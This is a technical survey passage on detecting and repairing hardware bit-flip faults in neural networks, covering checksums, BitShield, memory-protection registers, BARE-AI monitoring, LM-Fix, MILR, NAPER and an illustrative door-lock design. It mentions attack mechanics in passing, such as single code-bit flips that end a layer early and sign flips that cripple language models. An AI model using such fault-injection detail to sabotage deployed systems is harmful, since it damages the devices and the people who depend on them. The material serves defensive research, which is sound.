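A flip can also make outputs too small. If a divisor of 20 becomes 148, an output of 10 shrinks to 1 and an output of 3 to 0. A check for unusually large activations would miss this.

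Several of the defences described so far would miss a wrong scale factor. Randomized runs all use the same factor. The column-sum check compares the sums before the division, and repeating the division doesn't help if both attempts read the same wrong factor.

A checksum can detect a corrupted scale factor if it covers the factor, so developers need to know where the factor is stored. TorchScript stores it beside the weights. The DPU's compiler puts it in the instructions, which Gongye and Fei discovered by comparing compiled networks with the same structure and finding that the code was identical whenever the scale factors were. In TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, the working copy is in SRAM, so a checksum over the flash would not cover it.

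Gongye and Fei warn that extending a checksum from the weights to the whole file could add substantial overhead, since the weights were only about a tenth of their file. But their file was 5.8 KB, and in a large network everything except the weights adds little to the file size.

### Checksums on program code

Some developers compile a network into a standalone machine-code program. In 2023, *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* described integrity checks for such programs as an open problem. Chen, Yuan and colleagues proposed a solution in *BITSHIELD* (2025).

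They first flipped every bit of the code in 13 compiled image classifiers, one at a time. On average, flipping any one of 2.88% of the bits reduced a classifier to random guessing. They write that 8-bit networks were not notably safer, but their figures suggest some benefit. The share of these bits was 38% to 81% lower in the 8-bit versions than in the floating-point ones, although each 8-bit program still had more than 11,000 of them.

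Flipping a single bit in a network's code can disable a layer. On an Intel processor, the bytes 89 C3 are an instruction that copies one register to another. Flipping one bit turns 89 into C9, and the processor then reads the two bytes as two instructions that together end the function early, so the rest of the layer never runs. If the layer's output buffer still contains zeros, the network may give the same answer for every image.

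The same kind of flip can disable a checksum on the weights, because the comparison is also code. BitShield therefore uses two checks. Before each layer, the program computes a checksum of its own code and deliberately crashes if the result is wrong. This is affordable because the code is small, about 43 KB for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The other check examines the network's answer:

1. Measure how far the output probabilities are from an equal probability for every class.
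2. Calculate the gradient of this distance for the weights of the last layer, which shows how the weights would have to change to turn the answer into a random guess.
3. Add up the absolute values of the gradient.
4. Raise an alarm if the total is outside the range recorded on the training images, plus a margin.

If a layer ends early and leaves every class with the same score, the probabilities are already equal, so the gradient is zero. That should be below the normal range.

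Chen and colleagues make the gradient calculation depend on the code checksum, so that an attacker cannot skip the check by disabling a single comparison. The program XORs numbers in the calculation with the expected checksum, then with the checksum it has just computed. If the two checksums match, the operations cancel. For example, with a number of 12 and a checksum of 10, 12 XOR 10 is 6, and 6 XOR 10 is 12 again. If a changed instruction makes the computed checksum 11, the result is 13. Larger differences in the real 32-bit values can push the gradient outside its normal range.

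BitShield stopped an average of 97.51% of attacks on weights and code, including attacks by people who knew its design, and added 2.47% to the running time. Its checksum, Adler-32, uses no secret key, so an attacker could in principle forge it, though this would be difficult with Rowhammer.

Code outside the program needs its own protection. *ObfusBFA* (2025) describes FrameFlip, an attack on shared libraries such as OpenBLAS, which many programs use for matrix calculations. One flipped bit in the library can affect every neural network that uses it. Programs like those Chen and colleagues studied avoid this risk because they contain all their own operations.

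### Memory-protection registers

A fault in a processor's control registers can also undermine a network without changing it directly. On RISC-V processors, some registers define which parts of memory a task may read, write or execute. These settings can stop other software on the chip from overwriting the weights, but a faulty register can remove that restriction.

The registers change whenever the processor switches tasks, so one fixed checksum would not work. *The PMP Snapshot Engine* (Larmann, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2026) presents a hardware unit that instead stores a complete copy of the correct settings for each task in a small SRAM. At a task switch, the unit loads all the settings in one clock cycle. While the task runs, it continuously compares the registers with the copy and signals a fault if they differ.

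A fault could also damage the copy, so the unit arranges the copy's bits in a grid and stores a parity bit for every row and column. This detects any three flips. Four flips can escape detection if they form the corners of a rectangle, because every row and column then contains an even number of flips.

Larmann and colleagues also propose counting the ones in each column modulo 4. Four flips can still escape detection, however many column bits the designer adds, so their calculation that the scheme would detect any seven flips is wrong. For example, if the corners of a rectangle change from 1 0 in the upper row and 0 1 in the lower row to 0 1 and 1 0, every row and column still contains the same number of ones.

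In simulation, the team corrupted the settings at random and let one task try to read another's secret data. They ran 100,000 trials of each attack. Without protection, corrupted registers allowed the theft in 3.3% of trials. When the stored copy had no parity bits, corrupting it succeeded in 3.4% of trials. With the comparison and simple parity, neither attack succeeded. This puts the true success rate for random faults below about 0.003% with 95% confidence, but it does not rule out an attack with four carefully aimed flips.

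A glitch can also make the processor skip an instruction while it writes the registers, leaving an old setting in place. Setting up 16 memory regions took 40 instructions, and skipping either of two of them gave the second task access to the first task's data. With the new unit, the old setting no longer matches the stored copy. The program protects the copy when the software first creates it by writing each register from one list of settings and checking the register against another list.

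The version with simple parity and room for eight tasks increased the processor's area by an estimated 11.7%. It cut a full task switch from 757 clock cycles to 486, but setting up a new task took 49% longer. Duplicating the registers increased the area by only 6.4%, but it would not detect a skipped write or a value that was already wrong in memory. Other control registers, such as those for the clock, would need their own checks.

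### State that changes during normal use

The memory-protection settings change, but the processor has all the correct versions in advance. Other values depend on the input or on what a device has learned, so no stored reference can contain them ahead of time.

Activations change with every input, but each inference recomputes them, so repeating the inference is a suitable defence. Chen and colleagues exclude activations from the attacks they consider for the same reason.

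A language model's attention cache keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens (words or parts of words) so that the model doesn't have to calculate them again. The cache grows with each new token, but existing entries should normally stay the same. A program can therefore compute a checksum for each block of entries when it writes the block, and verify the checksum before reading the block again.

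A learned table is harder to protect because existing entries also change. Suppose its entries are 5, 8 and 2, with a saved total of 15, and a bit flip turns the 8 into 72. Learning then changes the 2 to 3. If the program adds 1 to the saved total, it gets 16, but the entries add up to 80, so the check detects the error. If the program recomputes the total from the table, it saves 80, and later checks miss the bad entry.

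Even a correctly updated checksum cannot detect a value that was wrong before the program stored it. This happened in the Q-learning experiments by Slooff and colleagues. In the small grid task, their defence of keeping three copies increased the table from 256 to 768 bytes and each update from 749 to 1,938 clock cycles, plus up to 447 for the vote. Choosing an action took 2.7 times as long.

The copies did not stop every error. Of 21,150 complete training runs with a glitch aimed at every update, 58 ended with a changed table, and six of those tables contained infinite values. Glitches during the vote sometimes reset a healthy entry to zero, which the program then had to learn again.

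A range check can catch some errors that all three copies share. In the grid task, rewards are 0 or 1 and correct table entries stay between those values, so a check could reject the entry of 1.49 from the earlier example, but it would accept 0.8 in place of 0.2. In the traffic-light controller, many of the wrong finite values were close to the correct ones, so a range check would probably miss them.

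Slooff and colleagues suggest rejecting infinite and NaN values before storing them, but did not test this. Such a check could be especially useful for a neural network that learns on the device. In their most damaging trials, a glitch during a single training step turned all 340 weights into NaN.

### Monitoring activity with BARE-AI

Another approach is to watch how the network behaves. In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) designed hardware counters that measure the activations in each layer, including their average, spread and how many are close to zero. A small classifier detects unusual combinations of these measurements. The method can detect an attack without reading the weights, and its overhead does not grow with the number of flipped bits.

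After an alarm, the system looks for the layers whose measurements have changed most. Suppose the share of zeros in a layer falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and its average activation rises from 2 to 3. Each measurement has changed by half its normal value, so the layer's score is 0.5. In layers with unusually high scores, the system replaces any weight far from the layer's average weight with that average.

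The researchers tested the method on weight flips in image classifiers and language models. For most image classifiers it detected more than 90% of attacks, but for language models the figure ranged from 74% to 95%. Detection also depended on which part of a 32-bit floating-point weight changed:

| Flipped bits | Detection accuracy | False alarms | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
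| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

In a separate test, the method detected a single random flip with 91.3% accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where evenly distributed flips should give about 79%, since 23 of the 32 bits are fraction bits. The single-flip test may have used a different mix of bits or another way of counting.

The single-flip test had a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. If that rate applied to every inference, a keyword spotter running ten times a second would raise a false alarm about every 2.4 seconds. The device would need to combine evidence from many inferences before acting.

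The repair worked well in some tests but not in others. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 0.1% after 15 flips and recovered to 67.4%. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model, fell from 67.3% to 22% and recovered only to 27%.

Repair was also weak when an attacker flipped the signs of large weights. After 100 such flips, repair raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 29.3% to 46.9%, compared with 93.1% before the attack. If a layer's average weight is 0, changing 0.3 to −0.3 leaves the weight equally far from the average, so the system cannot distinguish it from an uncorrupted weight of the same size and may reset both. Rahaman and colleagues nevertheless write that the repair is designed to catch large weights with flipped signs because they are extreme.

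The detection and overhead figures come from different versions of the classifier. Rahaman and colleagues measured accuracy with a combination of three larger classifiers on a graphics processor, which also simulated the counters. They calculated the hardware overhead for a much smaller neural network, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons. This version would add less than 3% to energy use, less than 4% to area and about 10% to running time. Using only 20 counters would reduce the extra time to about 6%. The smaller classifier might not detect attacks as reliably as the larger ones.

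The tests covered only weight flips, but the counters should also reveal many wrong scale factors. When Gongye and Fei flipped the top bit of the scale factors in ResNet-18, the entropy of the activations (how varied they are) fell by an average of 97%. BARE-AI can measure entropy, but its repair would not help because it would change correct weights and leave the wrong scale factor in place.

The monitor's data occupies a few kilobytes of SRAM and registers on the accelerator chip, which Rowhammer cannot reach. Rahaman and colleagues also propose parity bits for the counters, which change constantly, and a digest for the classifier's fixed parameters. For extra protection, they suggest an error-correcting code or three copies of the classifier with a majority vote. They estimate that these measures would add little overhead but did not test them against faults. Such protection would matter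 more on a device that an attacker can touch, because an electromagnetic pulse can corrupt SRAM too.

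## When to check and how to restore good state

A checksum or reference input reveals lasting damage only when the program runs the check, and until then the device keeps using the wrong value. The timing of the checks limits how many wrong results the device can produce, and the repair method determines how well it works afterwards.

### Results at risk between checks

Suppose a keyword spotter makes ten inferences a second and checks all its weights once a minute. If a weight changes just after a check, it can affect 600 results before the next check. If the change is equally likely to come at any moment, it affects 300 on average.

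The estimate of 300 affected results assumes that every check detects the damage. If each check has an independent 50% chance of detecting it, the program misses the damage once on average, and the expected number of affected results rises to 900. A program that repeats exactly the same test may miss a lasting error every time, so the number of affected results can grow without limit.

The interval between checks also sets a minimum error rate that voting cannot reduce. Suppose harmful corruption occurs once in 1,000 hours. With a reliable check and repair every minute, a weight is wrong for an average of 30 seconds per 1,000 hours, which puts about one result in 120,000 at risk. With only a weekly restart, about 8% of results would be at risk.

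Frequent checks take processor time. If a checksum needs five clock cycles per byte, a 168 MHz processor takes about 3 milliseconds to check 100 KB of weights. Checking once a minute uses 0.005% of the processor's time, and checking once per inference uses 3%.

### Choosing when to check

| When the check runs | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At boot | Changes to the model in flash | Damage after start-up |
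| When the model loads | Errors in copying the weights | Later damage, even on an idle device |
| Before each inference | Lasting damage since the last check | Damage during the inference |
| As the program reads each block | Damage up to shortly before use | Damage between the check and the calculation |
| After the inference, before the device acts | Lasting damage that arrived during the inference | Brief faults that left nothing behind |
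| In the background | Lasting damage, after some delay | Wrong results during the delay |

A background check spreads the work across many inferences. The keyword spotter could read 167 bytes of its 100 KB model after each inference and finish a pass in a minute. If each block has its own checksum, a corrupted model can still produce about 600 results before the check detects the change, and with one checksum for the whole model, it can produce almost 1,200. This is because if the first block changes just after the program reads it, the program doesn't read the wrong value until the next pass, a minute later, and compares the total only when that pass ends.

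*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks a language model after it generates an answer but before the user receives it. It runs a fixed test input through the model and compares the last layer's output with a stored reference. With a 200-token test input, this detected 91.1% to 99.8% of single random bit flips, depending on the model, and added 1.0% to 7.7% to the running time. *BitFlipScope* (2025) objects that an attacker could exploit the single fixed input, for example by choosing flips that don't change the model's output on that input.

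Tahmasivand and colleagues also argue that less frequent checks would still protect the answers, because a Rowhammer attack can take many hours to prepare. But, as with DeepDyve, slow preparation limits how often attacks succeed and doesn't shorten the damage from those that do.

### Damage between the check and the calculation

If a program checks all its weights before starting an inference, it may not use the last layer's weights until tens of milliseconds later. If one of them changes in that time, the calculation is wrong even though the check passed. Checking each layer just before using it shortens this gap, but the weights can still change between the read for the check and the read for the calculation.

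RADAR checks each block as the processor fetches it from DRAM into on-chip memory. The processor then calculates with the on-chip copy, so a Rowhammer flip in DRAM after the fetch can't affect that calculation. If the processor drops the block and fetches it again, the program must check it again. Li and colleagues chose this approach because an attacker can attack between periodic checks. It relies on their assumption that the attacker cannot change on-chip memory, but an attacker using electromagnetic pulses can.

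A second check after the inference detects any weight that changed during the inference and is still wrong at the end, so the program can discard the result. Only damage that appears after the first check and disappears before the second can escape both. Randomized self-reduction (RSR) is useful against such brief faults.

### Reloading and correcting

Reloading from a golden copy restores every weight exactly, however many have changed. It worked in every case of major degradation on the Neural Compute Stick 2. A microcontroller that runs from a copy of the weights in SRAM already has the original in flash, so it needs no extra storage for them. One that reads the weights directly from flash needs a second copy or a way to download one.

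An error-correcting code can repair a few wrong bits without a second copy. SANAI corrects weights as the program reads them. Its stronger code groups the top four bits of 12 weights into each codeword and can correct up to 12 errors per codeword. Flipping only sign bits causes at most 12 errors per codeword, one per weight, so the code can correct any number of these flips in the protected layers if the check bits are intact. Rahaman and colleagues flipped about 1.17 million sign bits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which cut its MMLU score from 71.0% to 23.6%. The correction restored every weight and the original score.

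Correcting a value as the program reads it does not repair the copy in memory, so errors accumulate until there are more than the code can correct. Rahaman and colleagues calculate that, if the check bits are intact, a codeword fails about three times in a million when 6% of bits are wrong, but 15% of the time when 20% are. *Scrubbing*, or checking the memory at intervals and writing corrected values back, prevents this build-up. It must happen before the errors exceed the code's limit, because otherwise the decoder may write back a wrong codeword.

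In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) studied how much damage a network can tolerate between reloads. They trained small networks so that most of each row of weights follows a pattern made from up to 32 cosine waves. During inference, if a weight departs sharply from the pattern, the program replaces it with an estimate based on the other weights. They simulated bit flips on six tasks in which the network predicts a number, such as a house price.

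Ma and Bloom's specially trained networks tolerated a median of 2.04 times as many flipped bits as unprotected ones before the prediction error rose by 5%. A standard code that corrects one wrong bit per word reached 1.62 times. For a 50% rise in error, the figures were 1.96 and 1.07. If flips arrive at a steady rate, the device can wait about twice as long between reloads. But Ma and Bloom assumed the scale factors stayed intact, and on one task the special training raised the error by 11.8% even without any damage.

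*Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights to satisfy chosen equations, such as making the last row equal to minus the sum of the others. Adding such a row to the earlier four-weight layer gives [[3, −2], [1, 4], [−4, −2]]. For the input (5, 7), the outputs are 1, 33 and −34, which add up to 0. If the 3 becomes −125, they add up to −640, which reveals the error without a stored checksum.

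The first column now adds up to −128 instead of 0, which gives the size of the error and its column but not its row. Further equations narrow down the row, and an optimization program searches for the smallest total change that satisfies them all. In tests with up to 210 wrong weights in one layer, accuracy stayed close to normal on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The method assumes that few weights are wrong, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that decoding takes more computation than with ordinary codes. Rounding the adjusted weights to 8 bits could break the equations, so a microcontroller version would have to choose integers that satisfy them exactly.

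### Setting suspect weights to zero

RADAR repairs a suspicious group by setting all of its weights to zero. This works because most weights in a large network are small. The next table shows accuracy after an attacker flipped ten chosen bits and RADAR zeroed the groups it flagged.

| Network | Undamaged | After the attack | Weights per group | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 18.0% | 8 | 81.1% |
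| | | | 16 | 78.0% |
| | | | 32 | 61.3% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.8% | 0.18% | 128 | 66.3% |
| | | | 256 | 65.0% |
| | | | 512 | 60.7% |

Zeroing smaller groups loses fewer healthy weights, but smaller groups need more signatures. For ResNet-18, shrinking groups from 512 weights to 128 raises signature storage from 5.6 KB to about 22 KB. Ten groups of 512 contain 0.04% of the network's weights, yet accuracy stayed nine points below normal after they were zeroed. The attack targets important parts of the network, so the zeroed groups probably matter more than average. Flips that RADAR missed also remain in the network.

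This repair zeroes up to 512 weights for each detected flip, so an attacker who knew the groups could erase valuable weights by flipping a harmless bit in the same group. Li and colleagues keep the grouping secret but did not test this attack. Zeroing is best used as a temporary measure to keep the device working until it can reload the model.

Putra and colleagues' method replaces faulty weights with stored values. They recommend keeping these values in radiation-hardened memory, because a fault in one would give every weight it replaces a wrong value.

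### Solving for the missing weights

Ponader, Kundu and Solihin (2020), in *MILR*, recover weights from known inputs and outputs. Suppose the intact four-weight layer returned (−1, 9) for the input (1, 2) and (7, 7) for (3, 1). If its first row is later damaged, the program can call the missing weights a and b and solve

a + 2b = −1 and 3a + b = 7

The only solution is a = 3 and b = −2. A random-number generator with a fixed starting value can recreate the inputs, so the program only has to store the outputs. But recovering four weights took four stored outputs, so this saves no storage compared with a backup. Convolutional layers can do better because they use the same filter at many positions, and each position supplies another equation.

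MILR also saves space by storing checkpoints (known-good values between layers) at only some points in the network. To repair a layer, MILR calculates forwards from the checkpoint before that layer and backwards from the checkpoint after it. If two layers between the same checkpoints are damaged, repairing either one relies on the other's bad weights and may fail.

On a network for handwritten digits, MILR restored 99.9% of the original accuracy after simulated faults inverted every bit in one of every 2,000 weights. On a small CIFAR-10 network with one of every 2,000 bits flipped, MILR retained 80.2% of the original accuracy, compared with 16.9% for the single-error-correcting code. Using both methods together restored the full accuracy. MILR could also rebuild a fully connected layer after all its weights were replaced by random numbers, but it could not do this for most convolutional layers.

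The check took 10 to 18 milliseconds on a desktop computer, about as long as one prediction. Repair time grew faster than the number of errors, and the network can't make predictions while the repair is running. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the check found every damaged layer in only 64.7% of tests. The missed errors usually had little effect on accuracy, but they could build up over time.

MILR needed 1.51 MB of extra data for that network, compared with 2.79 MB for a complete backup. For the digit network it needed 6.81 MB, slightly more than the 6.68 MB backup. A backup with a checksum can detect errors and restores every weight exactly, which answers Ponader and colleagues' objection that a backup cannot detect errors. MILR's data must also be in reliable storage, so MILR is worth using only where it saves a lot of space.

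*LM-Fix* uses similar equations but needs less storage because it repairs at most 50 wrong weights per layer. The extra data takes up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. LM-Fix first clears the cache, in case the damage is only there, then finds the faulty rows and columns, solves for the weights where they cross, and runs the user's prompt again. It treats the weights' bit patterns as integers, which avoids the rounding errors that affect MILR. The repair was more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

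### Continuing with a healthy model

A camera that must process every image on time may not be able to stop for a repair. *NAPER* keeps two networks with the same structure but different weights, and normally averages their answers. It also stores the sum of each pair of corresponding weights. For weights of 3 and 5, the stored sum is 8. If the 3 changes to −125, the pair adds up to −120, so the program detects an error. A checksum for each network's layer shows which layer is damaged, and the program recovers the weight as 8 − 5 = 3.

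The healthy network produces the output alone until the repair is complete. In a test on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for edge AI, the system processed four images a second while the researchers injected bit flips at five random moments. It met every deadline, whereas a version that repaired damaged weights by reloading them from disk missed some. Accuracy fell during repairs because the system lost the benefit of averaging.

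In normal operation, averaging two different networks was more accurate than voting among three identical ones. With MobileNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, averaging reached 64.3% accuracy and voting reached 57.1%. Both methods need about three times the memory of a single network, while checksums and a copy on disk need less than 2% extra working memory.

The repair fails if faults affect the same layer in both networks, or one network and the stored checksums. *NAPER* suggests keeping the checksums in secure memory or refreshing them periodically, which is safe only if they are recomputed from known-good weights.

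### An example design for a microcontroller

The following design is an illustration that nobody has tested as a complete system. It assumes a door lock that responds to a spoken command and stores a 100 KB network in flash, with a working copy in SRAM.

1. At start-up, protected boot code verifies a message authentication code (MAC) over the model, the program and a list of reference checksums in flash. It also rejects old versions.
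2. The program copies the weights into SRAM and sets up the scales and pointers.
3. Before each inference, it computes checksums over this working copy, including the biases, scales and pointers, and compares them with the references. It also checks the important control registers.
4. It runs the network. For the final fully connected layer, it makes two RSR runs with different random numbers and compares the results.
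5. Before unlocking the door, it repeats the checks from step 3.
6. If any comparison fails, it discards the result, verifies the stored model again, reloads it and repeats the inference on the same input.
7. If the second attempt also fails, it keeps the door locked and reports a fault.

The checksums detect lasting damage, while RSR detects brief faults in the layer that most directly determines the answer. Two runs are enough because the program can repeat the inference if their results differ, instead of taking a majority vote. To repeat it, the program must keep its own copy of the 490-byte input, since later layers may overwrite the original buffer.

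If inference takes 40 milliseconds, each of the two checksum passes takes 3, and verifying and reloading the model takes 35, a normal result takes 46 milliseconds. Recovering from a failure found at the last check takes 46 + 35 + 46 = 127 milliseconds, so a device that makes ten inferences a second would miss one deadline. The design is also briefly vulnerable after step 5, when a glitch could still change the answer or the instruction that unlocks the door.

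*Laser and Radiation Testing of Compiler-based Protection for Multi-Bit Upsets* (Baroffio, López and colleagues) tested a similar way of detecting errors and repeating the work on an STM32 microcontroller, though not with a neural network. The compiler duplicates a program's data and instructions and compares the copies. After an error, the system can restart an important task with the same inputs. Under laser pulses, silent errors fell from 0.635% of runs to 0.016%, and the recovery avoided downtime in more than 40% of detected errors.

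They also found that one particle or laser pulse could flip the same bit in two neighbouring words, so a corrupted value and its duplicate could still match if they were stored side by side. Storing the duplicates further apart reduced silent errors in one program from 0.196% of runs to 0.038%. The door lock should likewise store its reference checksums far from the weights they protect.

### When the protection itself is damaged

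If the golden copy in flash changes, the MAC check fails and the program must not load it. The program can try a second stored copy or download a new one. If neither works, it has to stop.

Reloading the weights alone does not stop false alarms caused by a damaged reference checksum, so the program should reload the references too. If the damage is in flash, the MAC reveals it.

A damaged checker is more dangerous because it may accept everything. The program can test for this by giving the checker a small block with a deliberate error, such as −125 in place of 3, and confirming that it raises an alarm. The boot code can also verify the checker's instructions at each startup. Neither test rules out a glitch that makes the processor skip one particular comparison.

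If the checks fail again immediately after a reload from a verified copy, a permanent fault is much more likely than a second random corruption. At one harmful corruption per 1,000 hours, the chance of another within a second is about one in 3.6 million. With a permanent fault, the error returns after every reload. For example, if the top bit of a memory cell is stuck at 1, a program that writes 3 there will always read back −125.

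To test for a stuck bit, the program can write 01010101 to the suspect byte, read it back, and do the same with 10101010. A bit stuck at 0 or 1 will fail one of the tests. If either test fails, the program can move the working copy to another part of SRAM. If both pass, the cause may be a faulty checker, a problem in the copying code or an attacker who is still sending pulses, so the device should stay in its safe state until someone inspects it.
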